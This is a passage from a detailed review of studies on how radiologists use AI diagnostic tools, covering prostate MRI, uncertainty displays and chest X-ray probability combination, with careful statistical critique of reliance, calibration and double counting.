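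These figures measure what radiologists say they trust, but the same survey suggests that a tool can also influence people who don't trust it. Of the teleradiologists, 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. One wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me", presumably by leaving a record that a lawyer could use if the radiologist turned out to be wrong. A doctor in that position might order another scan or soften the wording of a report without believing the alarm. Only 6.2% said that they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly after the tool found nothing. Del Gaizo warns against reading much into that figure, because few professionals like to admit to carelessness and some may not notice it in themselves.

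## Prostate MRI: performance figures and uncertainty displays

The radiologists in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues said they consider a model's performance first and its confidence second. Several experiments have used MRI scans of the prostate to test whether this information improves radiologists' decisions. Even experienced radiologists struggle to diagnose prostate cancer from these scans, and they often disagree about the same patient.

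Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, ran two experiments with the same eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy. Five of the eight rated their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,211 cases to detect clinically significant cancer, which roughly means cancer likely to cause harm if untreated. For each scan, the software displayed a yes-or-no prediction without a probability and, if the answer was yes, outlined the suspected cancer. Biopsy results determined the correct answer for every test case.

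### Seeing the prediction after making a diagnosis

In the first experiment, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of which showed cancer. They recorded their own diagnosis, looked at the model's prediction and then made a final decision. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 66.2%. The model alone was right 69.3% of the time, so the radiologists would have done slightly better by always following it.

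The explanation lies in the disagreements. The eight radiologists made 600 diagnoses between them, and 181 of these differed from the model's prediction. The counts that Chen and colleagues give in their appendix fill in the four outcomes described earlier:

| | Radiologist switched to the model's answer | Radiologist kept the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (109) | 29 | 80 |
| Model wrong (72) | 8 | 64 |

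The radiologists switched to the model's answer 27% of the time when it was right and 11% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they switched so rarely that this made little difference. They missed 80 right answers by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) and only eight by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance). If they had picked the right side in every disagreement, they would have reached about 81% accuracy, well above the model.

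Accuracy may be an unfair way to judge the radiologists, though, because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad. In 79 of the 144 cases in which radiologists stuck to their diagnosis, they had diagnosed cancer and the model had predicted none. They were right in 16 of these and wrong in 63, or about four false alarms for each cancer found, which many doctors would accept. In the other 65 cases, the model predicted cancer and the radiologists disagreed. Overruling the model avoided 48 false alarms but missed 17 cancers, or about three false alarms avoided for each cancer missed.

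The two habits are hard to justify together. Dismissing the model's alarms missed one cancer for every three false alarms avoided, so a doctor who would accept four or more false alarms to find one cancer should not have dismissed them. A doctor who would accept fewer than three should not have overruled the model to diagnose cancer in the 79 cases. The counts are small and the eight radiologists may have had different priorities, but caution about missing cancer can explain only part of their reluctance to follow the model.

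### Adding performance figures

At least 30 days later, the same radiologists took part in a second experiment. Before it began, each received a page showing their own accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the first experiment, before and after seeing the model's predictions, and the same measures for the model alone. The page also listed how often they had disagreed with the model, how often they had changed their minds and how many of those changes had been correct. They had to answer a question about the figures before they could continue.

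They then read 100 scans, 32 of them with cancer. This time they saw the model's prediction from the start, without first recording their own diagnosis. Fifty of the scans had also appeared in the first experiment.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment, all 100 scans | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
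| First experiment, 50 shared scans | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Second experiment, 50 shared scans | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

On the 50 shared scans, the radiologists' accuracy went from 65.7% to 64.7%, a difference well within chance, and they still did worse than the model. Their overall accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.6%, but the model, which had not changed, improved by even more. The new scans were therefore probably easier, which makes the shared scans a fairer comparison.

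The experiment can't show whether performance figures help, because Chen and colleagues changed two things at once. The radiologists received the figures, and they also saw the prediction before forming their own opinion. Suppose the figures led them to follow good advice and raised their accuracy by three points, while seeing the prediction first made them look less carefully and lowered it by four. Accuracy would then fall by one point, as it also could if neither change had any effect. The radiologists had also had more practice with the tool by then and may have remembered a few of the shared scans.

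To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one with the figures, one with the early prediction, one with both and one with neither. Chen and colleagues combined them to imitate how a hospital's use of a tool might develop over time. Their result shows the effect of the combination, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to give its radiologists performance figures.

The second design also makes reliance harder to measure. Final agreement with the model was 78.4%, up from 75.5% in the first experiment, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the radiologists followed it more. But the two percentages come from different sets of scans, and without a recorded first diagnosis, agreement is not evidence of reliance. The disagreements are easier to interpret. The radiologists overruled the model 173 times and were right only 61 times (35%).

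The figures may also have been less persuasive than they look. On average, a radiologist disagreed with the model on about 23 of the 75 scans, and the model was right in about 14 of those. If the two were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the model would still be right in at least 14 of 23 cases about one time in five. A radiologist who saw such a result could reasonably doubt that the model was better, especially if they had years of practice and had used the tool on only 75 scans.

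Questionnaires at the end of each experiment fit this reading. Average trust in the model was 3 out of 5 after the first experiment and 2.5 after the second, although the figures had shown that the model was on average more accurate than the radiologists. Their rating of its accuracy also fell, from 2.4 to 2.1. With eight people, these changes could be due to chance. By contrast, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians' trust rose when they were given a tool's performance figures. Presumably the effect depends on how good the figures are, and being right seven times out of ten doesn't sound impressive, even if it may be for this task.

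In the second experiment, radiologists were also slightly more confident in their diagnoses than when reading alone (3.43 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale, for the shared scans), but they were not clearly more accurate. They took about as long per scan as they had alone, just under two minutes.

Chen and colleagues found that a majority vote among the eight radiologists, taken after each had seen the model's prediction, was more accurate than the model in the first experiment but not in the second. The vote was right for 73.3% of scans in the first experiment, compared with the model's 69.3%, and for 75% in the second, compared with the model's 76%. Few hospitals could ask eight radiologists to read each scan.

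All these results are less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The model's 69.3% comes from 75 patients, which leaves a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues give a margin of less than five because they drew samples of 400 readings and treated each reading as independent. But having eight radiologists read the same 75 scans adds information about radiologists, not about how the model would perform on other patients. The finding that the radiologists seldom switched is better supported, since seven of the eight disagreed with the model on more than 20 scans each, and each of those seven switched in less than a third of the disagreements.

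### Heat maps that show their own uncertainty

When Chen and colleagues asked what would improve the tool, the radiologists' suggestions included a probability of malignancy and results in terms of PI-RADS, the standard scale for grading suspicious findings on prostate MRI. A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how confident the model is. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

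In *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022) showed radiologists heat maps together with a second map of how uncertain the first one was. One method, for example, generates the explanation repeatedly and displays how much it varies. Because this uncertainty concerns the explanation rather than the diagnosis, it can warn a radiologist that a highlighted area may be noise, but it doesn't give the probability that the patient has cancer.

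Ten radiologists took part, none of whom had worked with machine learning before. Each saw 24 scans with a heat map, four for each of six methods, and five scans without any explanation. Four of the six methods included an uncertainty map. For every scan, the radiologists had to decide whether a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) was present. The model's prediction was hidden, so they had to work out from the coloured areas what it might have found.

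Trombley and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if both of its components are high. The radiologists scored 58.8 without explanations, 63.9 with ordinary heat maps and 66.8 with heat maps and uncertainty maps. The researchers report that the best method, BayLIME, improved the score by up to 20%.

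The differences between the three scores are too uncertain to rely on, although their order is encouraging. The 95% intervals were 46 to 64 without explanations, 53 to 68 with ordinary heat maps and 62 to 74 with uncertainty maps, so each overlaps with the others. The score without explanations comes from 50 readings, five by each radiologist, and those five scans were not among the 24 that had heat maps. If those five were harder, the explanations would appear to help even if they did nothing. The evidence for the 20% gain is weaker still, because the figure is for the best of several methods, each with only 40 readings. With so few readings, one of the methods will usually look good by luck.

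By a rough calculation, an experiment that compares two separate sets of readings would need about 1,400 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 62% to 67%. Fewer would be enough if the same radiologists read the same scans both ways, but still far more than 50. Trombley and colleagues call their work a pilot study and say that firm conclusions need a larger sample.

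### What radiologists disliked about the maps

The comments are probably more useful than the scores. Radiologists wanted a map to mark the lesion precisely, without colouring much else. They preferred a gradual colour scale to a plain highlighted patch, with red meaning more important than yellow or green. They also wanted explanations like their own, such as one showing which zone of the prostate the lesion was in. Several maps highlighted inflammation instead of a lesion. When a map highlighted several areas, radiologists said the uncertainty map helped them decide which to take seriously.

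The clinicians tolerated some noise in the maps if the maps led them to something. A few reported that a map had drawn their attention to a small lesion they had missed, and they suggested using the maps to flag places for a second look. This would be useful in practice, but it is different from explaining a prediction. The chest radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues used the circles in a similar way, to find nodules they had missed.

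In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly*, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) looked further into these preferences by showing heat maps from five methods, without uncertainty maps, to ten radiologists with an average of 12 years' experience. The radiologists again saw four scans for each method and five without explanations, and they rated each method's usefulness from 1 to 5. Ratings ranged from 2.0 for SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among parts of the image, to 3.42 for DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a neutral reference image. The radiologists' complaints were much the same as before: visual clutter, poorly placed highlights and displays that did not match how they reason.

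Radiologists' usefulness ratings did not reliably predict which explanations helped them. Their performance improved with DeepLIFT, which they rated highest, and with SHAP, which they rated lowest, but worsened with SmoothGrad, which they rated between the two. This contradicts Trombley and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that radiologists do best with the explanations they rate highly, though with 40 readings per method neither finding is secure. A developer who chose a method based on radiologists' preferences might discard one that helps.

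The 2024 paper also reports results for heat maps with uncertainty maps, but the detailed ratings and the model's performance figures are identical to those from 2022. This part therefore appears to describe the same data and should not count as a second confirmation.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

In both prostate studies the radiologists never saw the model's prediction, so they could not be misled by a wrong one. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested that risk with microscope images of blood cells. Five medical experts answered nine questions each. For each image they saw the model's predicted cell type and an uncertainty score, then said how far they agreed with the prediction.

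Wang and colleagues chose three images that the model had classified correctly with low uncertainty and six that it had misclassified, three with high uncertainty and three with low. Experts gave 30 responses to the six wrong predictions, and 12 of those responses (40%) agreed with the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty score is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

That is correct, but it doesn't mean that the score was useless. Nobody judged the same images without it, so we can't tell whether the experts would have agreed with the wrong predictions more or less often. Half of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, which would encourage anyone to accept them. The 40% figure is very imprecise. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58% even if the 30 responses were independent, and they were not, because they came from five people looking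 at six images.

The experts then saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which highlighted the part of the cell that had contributed most to it. In one cell, the software highlighted the nucleus because its shape was unusual for the cell type the model had predicted. Such an explanation could show an expert what to check. Wang and colleagues give another example, in which a model that uses questionnaire data wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The software attributed about half of the uncertainty to the answer "smoker". An oncologist pointed out that a yes or no was not enough and that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked.

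After seeing the explanation, the experts reported whether their confidence in the prediction had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. It tended to rise for the correct predictions and fall for the wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, with the expert becoming more confident in four of the 15 responses.

The reason they gave was that, in all four cases, the explanation pointed to the same features that had made the expert unsure. They seem to have taken this as a sign that the model understood the image. But two doctors can agree about what makes a case difficult and both misdiagnose it. An explanation that matches an expert's doubts is plausible in the sense used earlier, and here that plausibility made errors more convincing.

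The choice of images also made the explanations look better than they should have. The test included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so an expert who lost confidence whenever the uncertainty score was high would have been right every time. In practice, many uncertain predictions are correct, and doubting all of them would lead to under-reliance on the model. The experts also reported only how their confidence had changed, not whether they would change their answer.

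### Larger tests of confidence displays

A more common display is a plain percentage next to the diagnosis. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested one with 28 clinicians in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in five rounds of ten images. They had no help in the first round and saw the model's diagnosis in the second. The third round added probabilities, the fourth added the location of the suspected tumour, and the fifth showed which parts of that location were more certain. The model's accuracy was 81%.

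Rezaeian and colleagues counted a prediction as low-confidence if its highest probability was below 90%. Participants trusted low-confidence predictions less than predictions shown without any probability, and agreed with them less, by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale in both cases. They also took longer to decide. High confidence made no clear difference to trust or agreement, so the detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that it "substantially increased trust".

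The abstract also states that high confidence led to over-reliance and so reduced accuracy. This finding looks like it comes from an error in the results table. The table lists the 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy with high-confidence predictions as statistically significant (p = 0.020), and the 8.7-point drop with low-confidence predictions as not significant (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the margin of error for low confidence would have to be about 30 times that for high confidence. The two margins are nearly equal for trust, agreement and time, and they would be nearly equal for accuracy too if the two p-values were accidentally swapped in the table.

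If so, participants were less accurate when the model had low confidence, and high confidence did no measurable harm. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, since images that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. That difficulty could also explain some of the extra time and lower trust, because participants did not see the same images with and without a percentage. They also did the rounds in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results.

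A better test would compare the same kind of advice with and without a confidence estimate, and report the results separately for right and wrong predictions. *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, in which ten clinicians looked for the defect in ultrasound images with and without a model's advice. Adding the model's confidence did not improve their overall performance. When the model was wrong, its advice made them less accurate, and showing its confidence lowered their accuracy further, to 64.9%. A confidence estimate is meant to help most in these cases, but it can do so only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. High confidence in a wrong prediction gives the clinician another reason to accept it.

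Some studies measure only how clinicians feel about a display. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that software had drawn around infected areas on spinal MRI scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45 seconds to about 39. Residents' trust rose the most, from 2.8 to 3.7. These results would be good if the physicians also noticed more of the faulty outlines, but over-reliance would also raise trust and shorten reviews.

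*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain a model was. In one, clinicians' performance improved overall but fell when the model was highly certain. That result closely resembles the one Rezaeian and colleagues reported, so it may not be separate evidence. In the other study, explanations helped experts when the model was uncertain, but did not help non-experts.

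### Lists of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a list of diagnoses, which is longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people did three non-medical tasks with no help, with fixed-length lists or with conformal lists. They were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length ones in all three tasks, although the lists did not always make them faster. Since both kinds of list suggest alternatives, the advantage probably came from the varying length, which showed people when to be careful.

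*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. A doctor can compare a calibrated probability of disease with the threshold for treatment, but a list that includes both a harmless cyst and a cancer does not show which is more likely. The doctor could choose only from the list, use it as a reminder of what to rule out, or ignore the model when the list is long, and each approach would lead to different decisions.

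A list of possible diagnoses adds little in the prostate experiments, where the question is whether a scan shows significant cancer. The list can contain "cancer", "no cancer" or both, and a list with both only indicates that the prediction is uncertain. Lists are more useful when there are many possible diagnoses, but they can then include some that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared conformal lists for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same images. The lists reliably included the true class, as the method guarantees, but often added unlikely ones. A clinician would have to spend time ruling these out or learn to disregard parts of the list.

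## Chest radiographs: the model's probability and the radiologist's own

A clinician's yes-or-no answer or rating shows whether a model changed their mind, but not whether it did so by the right amount. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists state the probability of each finding on chest radiographs (chest X-rays), with and without a model's probabilities. Because the radiologist and the model both give probabilities, researchers can calculate how much the radiologist should have changed their estimate.

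### Four ways of reading an X-ray

The X-rays came from 324 adult patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists saw each one either alone, with the model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and any laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, is a neural network from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It did not use the history.

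For each finding, radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area where the lung should contain air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an unusual appearance of the heart or the tissues around it).

Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each of the four ways. Another 33 read all 60 patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the case. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the model and then again with it. All of them first saw figures on the model's performance and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions. They probably knew more about the model than most hospital users would.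 Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

The prostate studies could check answers against biopsies, but most findings on a chest X-ray have no such test. Agarwal and colleagues instead judged answers by whether they agreed with a panel of five chest specialists, who read every X-ray with the patient's history. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

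By that standard, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the model's probabilities with the radiologists' gave an AUROC of 0.88. The model's rank depended heavily on who set the standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the model did better than only 43% of radiologists, or 48% if those participants had not seen the history. The panel had more expertise, but the other participants supplied about 16 readings per patient, compared with the panel's five, so it isn't clear which standard is more accurate.

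### What the model and the history added

The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. If the panel found an opacity and the radiologist said 70%, the error was 30 percentage points.

| | X-ray alone | Change with the model | Change with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the panel's verdict | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Distance from the model's probability | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
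| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists moved nearly a fifth of the way towards the model's probability, but on average this brought them no closer to the panel. The margin of error on the +0.3 is about 0.8 points either way, so any average benefit was at most about half a point. Paying some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

The history brought radiologists 4% closer to the panel. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists have useful information that the model lacks. This is plausible, but the panel had read the same histories, which weakens the evidence because anyone who saw them would tend to agree with the panel more. The benefit of the history disappeared when the researchers used a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray, and nearly disappeared when they corrected each radiologist's probabilities for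 over- and underconfidence.

The disappointing result is more robust. The model's average effect ranged from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse, depending on the standard.

### How to combine two probabilities

To combine probabilities, it helps to convert them into odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Suppose that 10% of patients of a certain kind have the disease, so the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 1 to 9. The radiologist's own evidence implies a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. These are 3.86 times the starting odds, so the radiologist's evidence has a multiplier of 3.86 (statisticians call this a likelihood ratio). The model's evidence implies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, which makes its multiplier 36. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct way to combine them, known as Bayesian updating, is to multiply:

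combined odds = starting odds × radiologist's multiplier × model's multiplier = 1/9 × 3.86 × 36 = 15.4

Odds of 15.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 94%. This is higher than both the model's 80% and the radiologist's 30% because the radiologist's evidence also raises the probability of disease: 30% is three times the usual rate for these patients.

A radiologist who gives the model's evidence half weight multiplies the odds by 6, the square root of the model's full multiplier of 36. The odds are then 1/9 × 3.86 × 6 = 2.57, a probability of about 72%.

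Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights that radiologists actually used from the 68 who had read the same patients with and without the model. Their formula was:

odds with the model = (radiologist's unaided odds)^d × (model's multiplier)^b

Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has d = 1 and b = 1. The best-fitting version had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the example, a radiologist with these weights would go from 30% to 55%, although the evidence justifies 94%. The result resembles that of the prostate experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which radiologists seldom switched to the model's answer even when it was right.

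It is unclear how much radiologists under-weight the model, because the calculation treats the slider position as the radiologist's actual probability. After the researchers adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the model and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. Some of the apparent neglect may therefore come from how people use a slider rather than from what they think of the model.

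### Counting the same evidence twice

The 94% is correct only if the radiologist and the model have independent evidence, but both judge from the same X-ray. Suppose the radiologist's 30% comes from a faint shadow, and the model's 80% already takes that shadow into account. The radiologist's opinion then adds nothing, and the right answer is 80%. Multiplying would count the shadow twice and overstate the probability by 14 points.

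Double counting can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 150 have a visible shadow. The model gives 108 of the patients with a shadow a 67% probability of illness and the other 42 a probability of 30%. It also gives 30% to 18 patients without a shadow, and about 1% to everyone else.

| | Ill | Well | Share who are ill |
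|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Model gives 30% | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Shadow, and model gives 30% | 18 | 24 | 43% |

The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, so 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of disease are ill. A radiologist who sees a shadow starts at 60%. The model's 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as a separate opinion will raise the estimate to 85%. The correct probability is 43% (bottom row). The radiologist should have lowered the estimate, because the model usually gives 67% to patients with a shadow, and 30% suggests that this shadow looks less like disease than most.

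Agarwal and colleagues infer that their radiologists made this mistake. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. A formula that ignores the overlap fitted the radiologists' answers much better than two versions that account for it. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, but they checked a rival explanation, that cautious radiologists simply report the higher of their own probability and the model's. This can't fully explain the results, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent.

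Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the model's probabilities were too high. In the researchers' check of the randomisation, the model's average prediction is about 31%, but the panel found the two main conditions in only about 15% of readings. If that average refers to the same two conditions, the probabilities on the screen were about twice as high as they should have been. Radiologists who trusted them would then have raised their own probabilities too often, even if they understood the overlap perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand what the model's predictions mean.

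Seeing the model's output can make radiologists' assessments worse on average if they neglect the overlap, but not if their only error is giving the model too little weight, because they would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. In the example with the shadow, giving the model little weight even reduces the harm from neglecting the overlap, because a radiologist with the estimated weights would move from 60% to 67% instead of 85%.

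### When the model is unsure

The average effect was near zero, but seeing the model's probability helped with some patients and did harm with others. When the probability was below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When it was between 20% and 60%, seeing it moved their assessments further away and led to more wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up. Seeing probabilities between 60% and 80% may have helped, but the numbers were too small to be sure, and very few patients had a probability above 80%.

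The researchers also report that the model helped radiologists who were unsure without it and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This result is less secure because of reversion to the mean. A radiologist who gives a probability of 5% on one occasion will probably give a higher one on another, because 5% is near the bottom of the scale and people are inconsistent. If the finding is absent, the later answer looks worse whether or not a model was involved. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a companion analysis of the same experiment. Grouping patients by the model's probability avoids it, because the model's output doesn't vary between readings.

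The results suggest that a confidence estimate does not protect radiologists from weak advice. A probability of 40% indicates that the model is unsure, but radiologists who saw it still did worse than those who saw no result from the model. Software could instead show a result only when the model is nearly certain, as the doctors in Toronto suggested to Tonekaboni and colleagues. Nobody tested this here, and it might work less well than the figures imply, since radiologists would soon learn that no result means the model is unsure.

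The experiment also had no group that saw only a yes or no. It can therefore show that uncertain predictions did harm, but not whether showing the probabilities increased or reduced that harm. Separating these effects would require randomly assigning the confidence levels.

### Dividing cases between model and radiologist

If the model helps radiologists with some patients and hinders them with others, a hospital could show them its output only in some cases, or leave some readings to the model alone. For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for using the model's probability to assign each patient to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's output. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the model's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as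 a missed finding.

If missing a finding costs less than $100, the model should read nearly all the X-rays. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half (51%), usually without seeing the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to combine evidence badly. If they combined it correctly, the best rule would give them the model's output for most of the patients they read. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, the rule would leave 21% of patients to the model, because a radiologist's opinion would not change the decision for them.

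The rule counts a reading as wrong when it differs from the panel's, and the panel ranks the model much higher than the other participants do. With a standard that favoured radiologists, fewer patients would presumably go to the model alone. The model may also have had an advantage because a Stanford team developed it and the patients came from Stanford.

The calculation also considers only one finding at a time, while a radiologist looks at the whole image. Suppose each of 15 findings required a radiologist for only 10% of patients, independently of the others. A radiologist would then be needed for 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, of patients, so most X-rays would still have to be read. The true figure would be lower because real findings often occur together, but a hospital cannot work out how many X-rays it can leave unread from a rule for airspace opacity alone.

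The rule also requires a model that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which several leading general-purpose models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, although their accuracy was improving fast. If a hospital divided patients by such a model's confidence, some of its worst errors would go through without a radiologist's review. CheXpert is old, however, and a more accurate successor would strengthen the argument for leaving readings to the model. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, some AI systems do better alone than people who have access to them, though such tests cover only part of clinical practice.

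Regulation currently allows only a few cleared tools to operate without a physician reading the image, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

### Could radiologists learn to use the model better?

The radiologists in the experiment never found out whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system who used an FDA-approved tool for pulmonary embolism on over 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the tool flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The weight radiologists give a model can therefore change a great deal, but a lower rejection rate is an improvement only if the flags they now accept are mostly right.

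Training radiologists only to trust the model more could make some of their estimates worse. It would help when the model has new information, as in the example where the right answer was 94%. But when the model is responding to the same shadow as the radiologist, giving its probability full weight leads to an estimate of 85% instead of 43%. Radiologists would have to learn how much the model's probability adds to what they have already seen. That is much harder to teach, and it may be impossible to judge from the probability alone.

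Better calibration would solve part of the problem, since developers could correct the model's probabilities before display if they were too high. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' error grew by about 2.9 points when the model overstated a probability by 20 to 40 points, but shrank by about 2.7 when it understated one by the same amount. One likely reason is that the radiologists' own probabilities tended to be too high, so a low number from the model corrected them. But calibration alone can't prevent double counting, as the example with the perfectly calibrated model shows. Correcting the radiologists' own numbers didn't remove the harm from uncertain predictions either.

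In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training models to focus on information that the human is not already using. The model's evidence would then be closer to independent of the radiologist's, and radiologists who treated it as independent would be closer to right. Such a model might be less accurate alone than one trained in the usual way but still more useful to a radiologist.

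Software could also combine the two probabilities. The radiologist would enter a probability before seeing the model's, and a formula that accounts for the overlap would calculate the result. The researchers used essentially this method to reach an AUROC of 0.88, a modest gain over the model's 0.85. Radiologists might exaggerate their probabilities to get the result they want, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a related success from pooling human and AI diagnoses, but that study used written case descriptions instead of images.

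The display in this experiment was also basic, giving a probability for each finding but not marking its location on the X-ray. Yu and colleagues suggest that such marks might help radiologists interpret the predictions, but warn that they would also give radiologists more to take in. In principle, a mark could show a radiologist that the model had highlighted the same shadow they had noticed, and that its prediction was therefore not a separate piece of evidence.

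### Which radiologists benefit

An average effect near zero could also mean that the model helps some radiologists and harms others. By Agarwal and colleagues' measure, 48% of radiologists did better with it. If a hospital could predict which radiologists would benefit, it could give the model only to them.

Yu and colleagues looked for such predictors among 140 of the radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the model gave a probability. The model's effect ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point decrease. These effects are noticeable but not large, since radiologists' average error without the model was between about 6 and 14 points. For the overall question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point decrease.

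Some of this spread is chance, since each radiologist read only 60 patients. Yu and colleagues adjusted for chance and then split the radiologists at the median benefit. The upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. The high statistical significance they report for this difference is uninformative, because the top half of any list sorted by benefit will have a higher average than the bottom half. The adjusted figures are better evidence that the radiologists really differed in how much they benefited.

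Yu and colleagues compared radiologists by years of experience (more or less than about six), specialization in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. None of these characteristics reliably predicted who benefited, even in combination. The group expected to benefit more based on all three improved by 0.07 points, and the other group by 0.09.

Skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited from the model either, which is surprising because weaker radiologists have more errors to correct. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. A simpler analysis makes weaker radiologists appear to benefit more, again because of reversion to the mean. A radiologist who has an unlucky run without the model will usually do better afterwards, with or without help. Radiologists who were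 better without the model generally remained better with it.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and found a more complicated pattern. It measured accuracy as the share of yes-or-no answers that agreed with the panel, and calibration as how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched that accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the model than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. The second result makes sense, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to accept advice.

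The evidence is suggestive at best. Calibration was predictive only when Martin also accounted for accuracy. The link was not statistically significant with another common measure of calibration, or in a subset of 140 radiologists. The effects are also small, with a typical difference in calibration associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point.

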